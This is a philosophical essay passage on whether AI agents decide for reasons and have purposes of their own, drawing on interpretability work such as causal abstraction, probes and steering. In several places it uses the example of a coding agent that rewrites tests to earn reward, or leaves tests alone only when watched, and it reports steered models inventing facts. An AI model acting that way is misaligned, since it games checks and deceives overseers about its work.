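An obvious objection is that these goals come from the trainer, not the network. Lockery and Stich make a similar point about the thermostat. Its metal strip indicates the temperature, which helps explain how the thermostat is wired, but only because an engineer noticed this and connected the wires to serve the engineer's own goals. *Machine Intentions* states the sceptic's general challenge, which is to explain how an artefact could act of its own accord if its design completely determines its purpose. According to Butlin, Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. That argument fails for neural networks, because they learn even though people build them.

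The trainer's role also does not settle whether a network has purposes of its own, because experimenters train animals too. In the experiment that Lockery and Stich use to explain Dretske's idea, a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. An experimenter arranged this, but it is still the rat that presses the lever to get food.

The experimenter decides when food arrives, but food is good for a hungry rat regardless of what the experimenter decides. Engineers, however, decide both what earns a network a reward and what the reward does, since the reward is just a number in the rule that updates the weights. If they reversed its sign, the network would learn to lose the game instead of winning it, and nothing in the network would make this a worse outcome for it. The objection therefore shows that the network's standard of success comes from outside, but not that its internal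 states have no effect on its behavior, or that they came to control its behavior for some reason other than what they indicate. A system might still choose for reasons while pursuing a goal that somebody else had set.

### Purposes that somebody else imposed

Nicholas Shea's paper "Agency, AI, and acting for a purpose of the agent's own" (*Mind & Language*, November 2026) treats the difference between having purposes and having purposes of one's own as fundamental. In a summary of the paper, *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), Shea agrees that AI agents act for purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which merely have effects. But he says the purposes of current AI agents are imposed from outside, whereas living agents have their own.

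Shea holds that AI systems lack purposes of their own even when they start pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever the tests pass, and it learns to rewrite the tests. The developers didn't want that, but the agent learned to do it because it earned the reward they had chosen, even though they had chosen badly. It is therefore plausible that the agent still has no purpose of its own.

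On Shea's account, purposes of one's own arise in nature in synergy with goal-directed behaviour, and nothing like this happens in present AI systems. The account therefore depends on how a purpose arises, not whether the system is made of living cells. Shea says that the account is not "organocentric" and that AI systems could develop in the same direction, and he already sees "tiny hints" of this. He also thinks that developers can instead make AI a more and more powerful tool, while living things remain the only source of purposes.

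On this view, a machine's purposes can still be more than a way of talking. In earlier work that Butlin summarises, Shea argued that learning from feedback can give a system's features real functions, as natural selection can. If an imposed purpose can be real, then Shea's distinction allows for a coding agent that weighs up its options and chooses for reasons but has no purpose of its own in doing so.

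Having purposes of one's own is also different from having purposes that fit together. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' good opinion. If he weighed these goals differently from one minute to the next, he would keep undoing what he had just achieved. Shea argues that agents need some way to keep such trade-offs stable, and that this becomes harder as they become more sophisticated. Many people do this badly even though their purposes are their own, and a machine with a single imposed goal might do it perfectly.

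### Staying alive as the source of goals

Others trace purposes to living things' need to keep themselves going. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell does this. Its chemistry produces proteins and fats, some of which form a membrane with pumps and channels. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, which maintains the conditions new proteins need to fold into working shapes. Each process needs the others, and all of them stop if the cell dies. The cell therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on existing. A language model's goal comes from people, even when it is as general as completing any text.

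Jaeger thinks that more weights or more data would not change this, because agency depends on how a system is organised, not on its size. Programs that copy themselves have existed for a long time, but he doubts that even a detailed simulation of a living thing would be an agent. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on different machines, whereas a cell has no comparable division between program and machine because its genes code for the enzymes that read them. He also argues that a system cannot have true general intelligence without goals of its own. That claim looks less likely than it did in 2023, because AI agents have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but his argument about the source of goals doesn't depend on how capable machines are.

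In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set three conditions for agency. An agent must maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, it must be the source of its actions, and those actions must be subject to norms that come from its own organisation. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body but fails the third condition because it serves no norm of theirs. A kitten being warmed by its mother gets what it needs but fails the second, because the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. This would exclude most neural networks, since training fits them to such a function.

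Yet Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to be alive. They suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity could also sustain themselves and so give rise to norms, and that robots might have something similar. A program might, for example, pay for its own server by selling its services. If engineers had trained it to pay the bill, staying online would be another goal imposed on it. But if the program changed how it worked to keep its income up, and would otherwise stop running, Barandiaran and colleagues would have some reason to take it seriously as an agent. Jaeger would presumably still refuse to call it one, because it could be moved to another machine unchanged.

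However, it is not obvious why keeping oneself going should create a goal. Bauer quotes the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that an animal's organs are indifferent to its survival, and that survival comes in only as an assumption made by an onlooker. Some lifeless things also last because of their effects. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but the leak isn't trying to survive. Jaeger can answer that a cell, unlike a leak, builds the structures that keep it going. But James would still ask why building them makes anything that happens to the cell right or wrong. Bauer thinks a satisfactory account of natural purposes has to answer that question, and tries to answer it by showing that nature contains real norms.

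Even if self-maintenance creates goals, self-maintenance alone doesn't produce choice for reasons. A bacterium needs food and swims towards it, but probably doesn't represent swimming elsewhere as an option. A coding agent may represent two ways of repairing a function, although it needs neither. Someone who denies that it chooses between them has to show that it can't represent anything without goals of its own.

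The philosopher Tom Cochrane argues in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) that a system with no goals of its own has no mental states. Mental states are about things, and Cochrane holds that perceiving or thinking about something means actively picking out some part of the world, which is a task performed for a goal. AI agents invent sub-goals that nobody expected, but Cochrane says these are meaningless apart from what people want. He compares them with running past a defender in football, which is pointless unless the player is trying to score. In his view, living things have goals of their own because their minds develop out of the processes that keep their bodies alive, and so they care what happens.

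The step from being about something to performing a task is the weakest part of this argument. A tune stuck in someone's head is a mental state about a tune, but the person may be trying to get rid of it. Even if thinking is always a task, it doesn't follow that the goal behind it must be the thinker's own. A translator at a trial has to understand what the witness means, and she doesn't understand any less because the court chose the task. Cochrane could reply that she has other goals, such as earning a living, and that understanding speech grew out of such goals. Human minds may have come about that way, but this doesn't show that every mind must.

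### People's goals come from somewhere too

People do not choose their first goals any more than machines do. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and a fear of falling, parents teach them to want good marks, and employers set them targets. If a goal that comes from outside is not one's own, people may have no goals of their own either.

Dretske's account deals with evolution by not counting reflexes that evolution wired as behaviour done for a reason. A habit can count, if the animal learned it because of what its own inner states indicated. The bird may have inherited its dislike of foul tastes, but it learned for itself to avoid striped beetles. The difficulty is that much the same can be said of what a network learns from a reward that engineers fixed in advance.

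Jaeger also accepts that natural selection shapes behaviour, but points out that nobody set the organism the goal of staying alive. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) gives a somewhat different reply. Genes may make a hare cautious, but the hare settles on the spot whether to dart left or right, hide or stand its ground, using what it has learned and what is happening around it. This is true, but a coding agent also settles which file to open and which line to change, and the programmer may have no idea what it will do. The article also describes a view that agency is simply the ability to set such immediate goals and act on them, and on that view the coding agent seems to have agency.

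A goal is not foreign to the one who has it merely because somebody else intended it. Suppose parents select an embryo's genes so that their daughter will love music. If the selection works, she plays the violin because she loves it, and the love is hers although her parents planned it. An engineer can impose aims and natural selection cannot, because it has none, but this difference alone does not show that an engineered system's goals are not its own. Defenders of accounts based on self-maintenance can reply that the girl is a living being with needs, whatever her parents planned. Shea could likewise appeal to how the girl's purposes developed as she began to act on them.

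Upbringing looks even more like training, since parents praise some behaviour and punish other behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that a social norm becomes a person's own when the person takes it in and acts on it, and success or failure makes a difference to them. A boy brought up to be honest may lose a friend, and think less of himself, if he lies. A language model trained to be honest also follows the norm when no trainer is present. If it lies after training, though, its weights usually stay the same, and it has no friendships that the lie could damage. During training, a lie may change its weights, but it is hard to say whether that change is bad for the model.

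Employment poses a different problem for this view, because an employee may never adopt the employer's goal. An accountant can prepare a tax return for a client she dislikes without caring whether he saves money. She still decides which deductions to claim, and she has reasons for her choices. Cochrane could point out that she took the job to support herself, and that an AI agent has no such concern behind its assigned task. But her salary explains why she prepares the return, not why she claims one deduction and leaves out another. If her choices of deductions are decisions, then choosing the means to someone else's end can be a decision, and lacking a purpose of its own doesn't prevent a coding agent from making one.

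The accountant can also refuse to file a false return, or give up accountancy. Chai and Railton observe that people revise their final goals as well as their plans, and that nothing in the idea of agency requires goals to come from outside. A woman raised to take over the family farm may decide at thirty to become a teacher instead. One could trace her interest in teaching to her genes and childhood, so her goals have outside sources, as a machine's do. They differ from a machine's in that she has many of them, cares about them even when nobody has given her a task, and can give up one for the sake of another. These are differences of degree, and engineers could build systems that narrow some of them.

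## Whether a network's decision is a real cause or a way of talking

An accountant's reasons for claiming a deduction matter only if they affect what she writes on the return. In a neural network, reasons can seem to have no effect, because the arithmetic and any random draws already fix the output. If so, saying that the coding agent "was trying to leave the test alone" when it corrected the leap-year function is only a convenient way of talking.

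### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this problem about people. *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies, 2009) gives a simplified version of his argument. Here is roughly how it applies to a woman who decides to raise her hand.

1. Her decision is not identical to any particular state of her nerve cells, because different states could have amounted to the same decision.
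2. The decision supervenes on the state of her nerve cells, which means that it could not have been different unless something in that state had been different too.
3. The state of her nerve cells was sufficient to make her hand go up.
4. If one state is sufficient for an effect, no distinct state that supervenes on it can cause that effect.
5. Therefore, her decision did not cause her hand to go up.

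The argument works just as well with activations in place of nerve cells, so it cannot show that people decide and networks don't.

Kim argued against the view that decisions have effects even though they are distinct from the brain states they supervene on. One reply is to deny that they are distinct and say that the decision is the state of the nerve cells, in which case it has whatever effects that state has. Someone who thinks networks can decide could likewise say that the coding agent's goal is a certain pattern of activations. But the agent might have the same goal in two runs where nearly every activation differs, and this reply doesn't explain what the two runs have in common.

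### Causes that make a difference

List and Menzies reject the fourth premise, which philosophers call the exclusion principle. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon has learned to peck only at red things. Someone shows it a crimson card, and it pecks. The card's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, so the exclusion principle implies that its being red did not cause the peck. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet card, and naming crimson as the cause wrongly suggests that it wouldn't.

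On their account, a state makes the difference to an effect if two things are true:

- in all relevantly similar situations where the state is present, the effect occurs;
- in all relevantly similar situations where the state is absent, the effect does not occur.

For example, the one-unit brake's weighted sum before the training step was 2.0 × nearness + 1.0 × speed − 1.5. If the brake engages when the unit's output is above 0.5, the car brakes whenever the sum is above zero.

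| Possible cause of the braking | Does the car always brake when this is true? | Does the car never brake when this is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness is exactly 0.9 and speed is exactly 0.6 | Yes | No. With 0.8 and 0.6, the sum is 0.7 and the car brakes |
| The sum is above −0.5 | No. With 0.4 and 0.4, the sum is −0.3 and the car doesn't brake | Yes |
| The sum is above zero | Yes | Yes |

The output depends on whether the sum is above zero, a condition that countless pairs of readings could meet. The exact readings are too specific to be the cause, and "above −0.5" is not specific enough. The arithmetic fixes the output in every case, but the higher-level state can still have a causal role.

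The philosopher John Campbell has a related idea, the control variable. Changing a control variable systematically changes the effect, as turning a volume knob changes how loud a radio is. The braking unit's sum is a control variable for its output, which rises steadily from 0.27 to 0.73 as the sum goes from −1 to 1.

List and Menzies discuss a similar case in brains, which the philosopher James Woodward had used for the same purpose. Richard Andersen's team recorded neurons that encode where a monkey intends to reach. Using the neurons' average firing rates, a program predicted with 67.5 per cent accuracy which of eight targets the monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of firing give the same average, and the monkey would presumably have reached for the same target if the neurons had fired in a slightly different order. So the intention, rather than the exact sequence of firing,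 makes the difference to where the monkey reaches.

This result isn't guaranteed. If a pigeon has learned to peck only at crimson, then crimson makes the difference and red doesn't. List and Menzies prove that a higher-level cause rules out a lower-level one exactly when the effect would still have occurred after some small change in how the higher-level state came about. If any such change would have prevented the effect, both levels can make the difference. So the coding agent's goal causes the correction if the agent corrects the function however the programmer words the request, and would have done something else without that goal. If the agent corrects the function only when the request ends with a full stop, the goal is also present in runs where the agent changes the test, so the goal doesn't make the difference.

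Kim would reply that a cause must produce its effect, and that it isn't enough for the effect to depend on it. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what producing is. If it only means that the cause guarantees the effect under many conditions, then a contraceptive pill produces non-pregnancy in a man who takes it. In a computer, the multiplications supervene on voltages in transistors. If only the lowest level produces anything, then the multiplications don't cause the output either. A critic of AI then can't say that the arithmetic produced the output instead of the decision, even if each multiplication seems to produce the number that the next step uses.

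A better objection is that the account depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. If we consider only situations in which the car's speed is 0.6, "nearness is above 0.45" makes the difference to braking just as much as "the sum is above zero". Woodward thinks the context and the rules of each science settle which changes to consider. He also observes that people are reluctant to call something a cause if its effect depends on a fragile chain of events. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a letter of recommendation gets one applicant a job, so another applicant takes a job in a distant city, where she meets her husband. Without the letter, none of the couple's descendants would have been born or died, but few people would say the letter caused those deaths. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two other objections and doubts that difference-making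 refutes the exclusion principle.

Even if the account is right, it shows only that higher-level states can be causes. The braking unit has such a state but is not an agent, because it represents no options or goals. Similarly, List and Menzies's example of a threshold is a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 milligrams or more, but the drug does not decide to cure them.

### Swapping a state from one run into another

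Researchers can read and overwrite every activation in a neural network, so they can come close to rerunning a decision with one internal state changed and everything else the same. Nobody can do this with a person's intentions. Since 2021, Atticus Geiger and various co-authors have developed a method for this, based on a theory called causal abstraction. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard use the theory to explain what it takes for a network to carry out a particular algorithm.

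Researchers propose a simple causal model of how the network reaches its output and specify which activations correspond to each step. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations for one step from one run into the other, and let the network finish. If the proposal is right, the output should change exactly as the causal model predicts.

Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors at the front and two at the rear, each reading 0 or 1. A warning light should come on if the sensors disagree in exactly one pair, which suggests a faulty sensor, but not if they disagree in both, which suggests heavy rain. For each pair, the network has two units like those described earlier, whose outputs add up to 1 if the sensors disagree and 0 if they agree. Two more units compare the front and rear totals, and the light comes on if these differ. The proposed model has three steps: check the front pair,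 check the rear pair, and compare the results.

In one run, the front sensors read 1 and 1 and the rear sensors read 0 and 1. The front total is 0, the rear total is 1, and the light comes on. In another run, the front sensors read 1 and 0, so the two front units give 1 and 0. If we copy those two activations into the first run, the front total becomes 1, which equals the rear total, and the light stays off, as the model predicts.

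Four sensors can give 16 sets of readings, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose the two runs. The prediction is correct for all 256. Suppose a researcher proposed instead that only one of the front units, the one that subtracts the second reading from the first, records whether the front pair disagrees. Copying only that unit's activation gives the predicted result in 168 cases, or 66 per cent, which is better than a coin toss but shows that the proposal is wrong. Researchers call the percentage of correct predictions the interchange intervention accuracy.

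The swap also tests whether a state represents something. Geiger and colleagues adopt three requirements: the state must carry information about something, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. After the swap, the front units have the activations that go with disagreement even though the front sensors agree, so the light is wrong. In a fairly clear sense, the network has made an error about the sensors, provided we already accept that its inputs are about them.

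In trained networks, the information is rarely in separate units. It might be in the sum of two activations, while their difference serves some other purpose. Suppose the activations are 3 and 1 in one run, with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and 1 and 1 in another, with a sum of 2 and a difference of 0. To swap only the sum, a researcher gives the first run the second run's sum of 2 but keeps its own difference of 2, which makes the activations 2 and 0. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, that is, whether both pairs match or neither does. No grouping of its units fitted the obvious three-step model, but the model fitted after the researchers rotated the axes along which they measured the activations, much like switching from two numbers to their sum and difference.

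### If any network can match any algorithm

Allowing researchers to redescribe the activations raises an old problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, by a loose enough standard, almost any object runs almost any program. A rock in the sun passes through a series of slightly different temperatures. Someone could label the first "compare the options", the next "choose braking" and the next "brake", then say that the rock had run a braking program. If such labels are enough, finding a decision in a network means no more than finding one in a rock.

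The usual answer is that a program also determines what would have happened with a different input, and the labels on the rock don't. Causal abstraction includes this requirement, since each swap tests what would have happened otherwise. But the problem returns in a stronger form if researchers may use any mapping they like between activations and steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with such freedom, and under fairly mild assumptions, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves the same task. The assumptions include that the network is large enough for the algorithm and that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. An extremely complicated mapping can then use the activations to identify the input and replace them with activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, so in effect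 the mapping runs the algorithm rather than the network doing so.

They also trained such mappings in practice. One task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one inner step, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough mapping, swaps gave the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time in language models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, so they had no way to tell a giver from a receiver. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network works in the proposed way.

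Most researchers deal with this by allowing only rotations or other linear mappings, which are essentially sets of weighted sums. This restriction is reasonable because the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information in that form. But some small networks store information in ways that no linear mapping captures, so the restriction can cause researchers to miss real structure. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be, and advise researchers to decide case by case. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further safeguards: assigning each variable to only one step, penalising mappings that ignore real causal influences, and changing several steps at once. These make contrived mappings less likely but don't rule them out.

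Linear mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. If one of the model's states records whether to carry a one, then replacing that state during 27 + 64, which has a carry, with the state from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a linear mapping that made such swaps work well. But when they deleted the activations it had picked out, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Deleting random activations in the same layer had about as little effect.

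The mapping had connected two unrelated patterns of activations. One correlated with sums that need a carry, and the other could raise or lower the answer by ten, but the model didn't seem to use the first to control the second. The deletion test is strong evidence that the model did not rely on the state, though not conclusive, because a network can sometimes compensate for a deletion. A study of the coding agent could go wrong in the same way. One pattern might correlate with requests to leave the tests alone, and another might be able to make the agent edit them. A swap that connected the two would appear to reveal a goal that the agent never acts on.

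Philosophers have proposed other restrictions, such as allowing only mappings that pick out "natural" properties, or requiring an independent account of what the network's states represent. But naturalness is hard to define, and explaining what the states represent would first require settling the disputes about intentionality. Geiger and colleagues instead accept that a network may carry out many algorithms in a minimal sense, and ask which of them explain what it does with new inputs. If a child who can compare shapes and faces really uses the three-step method, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, once she can tell them apart. Sutter and colleagues' mapping for the sentences about gifts failed this kind of test because it did badly on names that were not in the examples used to fit it.

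Predicting new cases is the best of these standards, because a researcher can't guarantee success by making the mapping more complicated. Someone still has to choose which new cases matter. But once they have chosen the cases and fixed the mapping, whether the prediction holds is a fact about the network, not a way of talking.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Another approach ignores the inside of the system and asks which description predicts its behaviour better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by saying how it responds to each situation, and as an agent by giving a goal and assuming that it usually takes the best step towards it. Let D be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and A the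 average for the agent descriptions, with more plausible descriptions counting for more. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule makes the probability that the system is an agent

A / (A + D).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions were rules that gave the triangle's next move from its last move and what was in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The agent descriptions had only four goals, one for each balloon. The table shows how badly each kind of description predicted the triangle's path, measured as the negative logarithm of D or A (lower is better).

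| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the straight path, the two numbers differ by about 6.85 before rounding, so A is about 940 (e^6.85) times as large as D. This makes the probability that the triangle is an agent 0.999. For the random moves, the probability is 0.08, although neither description predicts them well.

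By this standard, a system can be an agent even if it only reacts. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network proposes a move from the current position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, which is much longer than "It wants to win at Go." The calculation resembles List's question of whether the agential view gives a better explanation, but in numerical form.

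However, whether the triangle counts as an agent or a device depends on which descriptions one includes. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. When the agent descriptions allowed only one fixed goal, they scored 92.1 against 64.5 for the device descriptions, so the triangle was classified as a device. When they allowed occasional changes of goal, they scored 30.3 for the same path, and the triangle was classified as an agent.

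How one measures simplicity also matters. If a description is a computer program and only its length counts, a device description can contain a planning program and a goal, so it need never be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the program's running time, which reduces this problem. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power, so they call their definition of agency relative.

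More recent work has mostly confirmed that behaviour alone leaves the question open. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives a mathematical account based only on a system's visible behaviour, and holds that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. It also raises the problem of telling a goal from a more detailed version of it. A coding agent that never edits a test while a programmer is watching could have the goal of leaving tests alone, or of leaving them alone only when someone is watching.

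*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore considers what agents represent as well as what they do. It points out that a system with the wrong goals may still behave well because good behaviour is useful to it. A swap could help distinguish the coding agent's two possible goals. Researchers would need to find a state that represents whether anyone is watching, check that it has this role in new tasks, and copy it from an unwatched run into a watched one. If the agent then edited the test, the more detailed goal would be the better explanation.

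## Experiments on when language models settle on an action or answer

A state inside a language model would function as a decision if it formed before the output, depended on the reasons for and against that output, and helped to cause it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can record or change a model's activations at every step as it does so. Their experiments suggest that a model sometimes settles on a choice before it writes any reasoning and sometimes only near the end of its reasoning.

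### How probes and steering work

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. The simplest probes do the same calculation as the one-unit brake. Suppose a model can either call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one, and researchers record two of its activations just before it starts to write. If the probe's trained weights are 1 and −1, activations of 1 and 2 give a weighted sum of −1, which the probe converts to a 0.27 probability of a tool call.

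Researchers often grade such a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the model called a tool gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two cases with a tool call, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two cases without. The case with the tool call scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

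A probe can succeed by detecting a by-product of a choice, just as some neurons correlate with a monkey's choice without being necessary for it. Steering tests whether the activations affect what the model does. Researchers average the activations over cases with a tool call, then subtract the average over cases without one. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). Adding this vector to activations of (1, 2) gives (3, 1), which raises the probe's estimate from 0.27 to 0.88. The researchers then let the model continue and see whether it calls the tool.

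### Choosing a tool before reasoning about it

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The requests came from two sets of test questions, When2Call and BFCL, and each included a list of available tools, which could be empty. The model had to either call a tool or respond another way, such as by answering directly, asking for missing details or saying it couldn't help.

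Before the models had written any reasoning, probes predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three of them. The predictions got worse shortly after the reasoning began and were nearly perfect by its end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80 per cent of the time.

For the steering test, the researchers took 100 cases in which a model had called a tool and steered it away from the call. They also took 100 cases in which it had not called a tool and steered it towards calling one. The table shows how often the choice flipped at the strongest setting.

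| Model and test | Flipped away from a tool call | Flipped towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices, so the flips were not just the result of disturbing the network.

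In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it couldn't play a song and told the user so. With steering, it reasoned that the user wanted the song and the available function was the volume control, so the correct action was to set the volume to 100. In another case, the user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, the model ran the search immediately. When the researchers steered it away from the tool, it reasoned at length about whether the city's name needed a state after it, then asked the user for more information.

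Such justifications were common. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare the steered and unsteered texts. On When2Call, the two gave the same verdict in 58 of the 62 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those 58, the verdict was that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

The results are good evidence that the models' activations before the reasoning predict the choice, and that pushing activations in the predictive direction can change it. They are weaker evidence that the model has already decided by then. When a user asks for a song and no music player is on the list of tools, the prompt nearly determines the choice, so a probe could do well by detecting that no tool fits. The researchers also computed the steering vector from activations before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model wrote, so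 it could have changed the reasoning or the final choice directly. And Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned than when it had to answer at once. On When2Call, for example, steering towards a tool call succeeded in 62 per cent of cases with reasoning and 29 per cent without. If the reasoning had only justified a decision already made, it shouldn't have made that much difference.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar pattern in five models not specially trained to reason. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Before a model began reasoning, probes predicted its answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the steps generally helped the models most. When the researchers steered a model towards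 calling a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that he was a basketball player. Other steered models stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The researchers kept steering through the final answer, so they accept that part of the effect may have come from pushing the answer itself. They had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

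### What a probe may be reading instead

Suppose a model is solving a puzzle about which of five people owns a boat, and it has just written "It could be". Its activations must contain what it needs to write the next name. A probe that detects "Anna" in those activations may have found the model's final answer, or only the next name it will write before ruling Anna out.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the next name a model would write and another to predict its final answer from the same activations. They tested the probes on puzzles the model solved correctly, just before it first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was correct 96.6 per cent of the time, against 23.4 per cent by chance, while the probe for the final answer was correct 22.1 per cent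 of the time, against 18.6 per cent by chance. The final answer became easy to predict only when the model was about to write it, with accuracy rising from 18.2 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion to 85.7 per cent one token before.

The order reversed with another model and task. When Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions on general subjects, probes predicted its final answer much better than the option it was about to mention, even before it had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 per cent, so the probe was tracking what the model would answer rather than what was correct. Han and colleagues had changed the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all at once, so they don't know which change reversed the result.

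Their criticism applies strongly to anyone who reads a candidate from the middle of a reasoning trace and concludes that the model has chosen it. It applies less to the experiment with tools, because before its first token of reasoning a model is about to write something like "The user said", not the name of a tool, and because the case for an early choice there also rests on steering. Han and colleagues tried steering too, but it changed the final answer in none of 400 puzzles, even when they steered at the point where the model wrote the answer, so they draw no conclusion from steering about what causes the answer.

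In an exploratory test, they also replaced a layer's activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70 per cent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent when they swapped nothing. Evidently, the name a model is about to mention can change without changing its conclusion.

### Choices that form during the reasoning

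In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read a conversation among several people and either step in, for example to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe on its activations predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the text of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations held little sign of a choice beyond what the text already suggested. After the model reasoned, the probe reached 0.976. Some of this rise may be trivial, because the model may have already written down its choice.

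Mendi and Bent also trained the same model to give its choice directly. A probe on this version reached 0.997 before the model produced any output. The same network design can therefore produce a choice immediately or while writing text, depending on its training and how people run it.

When a model settles on an answer also depends heavily on the kind of task. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after every sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. Averaged over all the tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of cases, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. When the model had to pick a tool from a list, its choice stayed the same throughout in 97.7 per cent of cases, compared with only 19.4 per cent when it had to work out a number. One would most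 expect an early decision when a model is choosing a tool, so results about tools are a poor guide to other tasks.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked models whether a given digit appears an odd or an even number of times in a sequence. Each new occurrence changes the answer, so a model that counts step by step can't determine it until the end of the sequence. With one digit left to process, a probe on Qwen3-32B gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.94. On questions of common sense or general knowledge, probes found an early signal of the answer, but it was less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret this signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it.

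*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models could often give the right result of a calculation straight away, got worse at doing so partway through their working, and settled on it only near the end. By contrast, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found a sharp point after which the answer hardly changed, with up to 87 per cent of the reasoning tokens still to come. The position of that point depended more on the model family than on the question's difficulty.

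Models can also plan a short way ahead without writing the plan down. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a poem whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". This comes close to a small decision, because the model represented a possible ending before it began the line, and that representation affected the words leading up to the rhyme.

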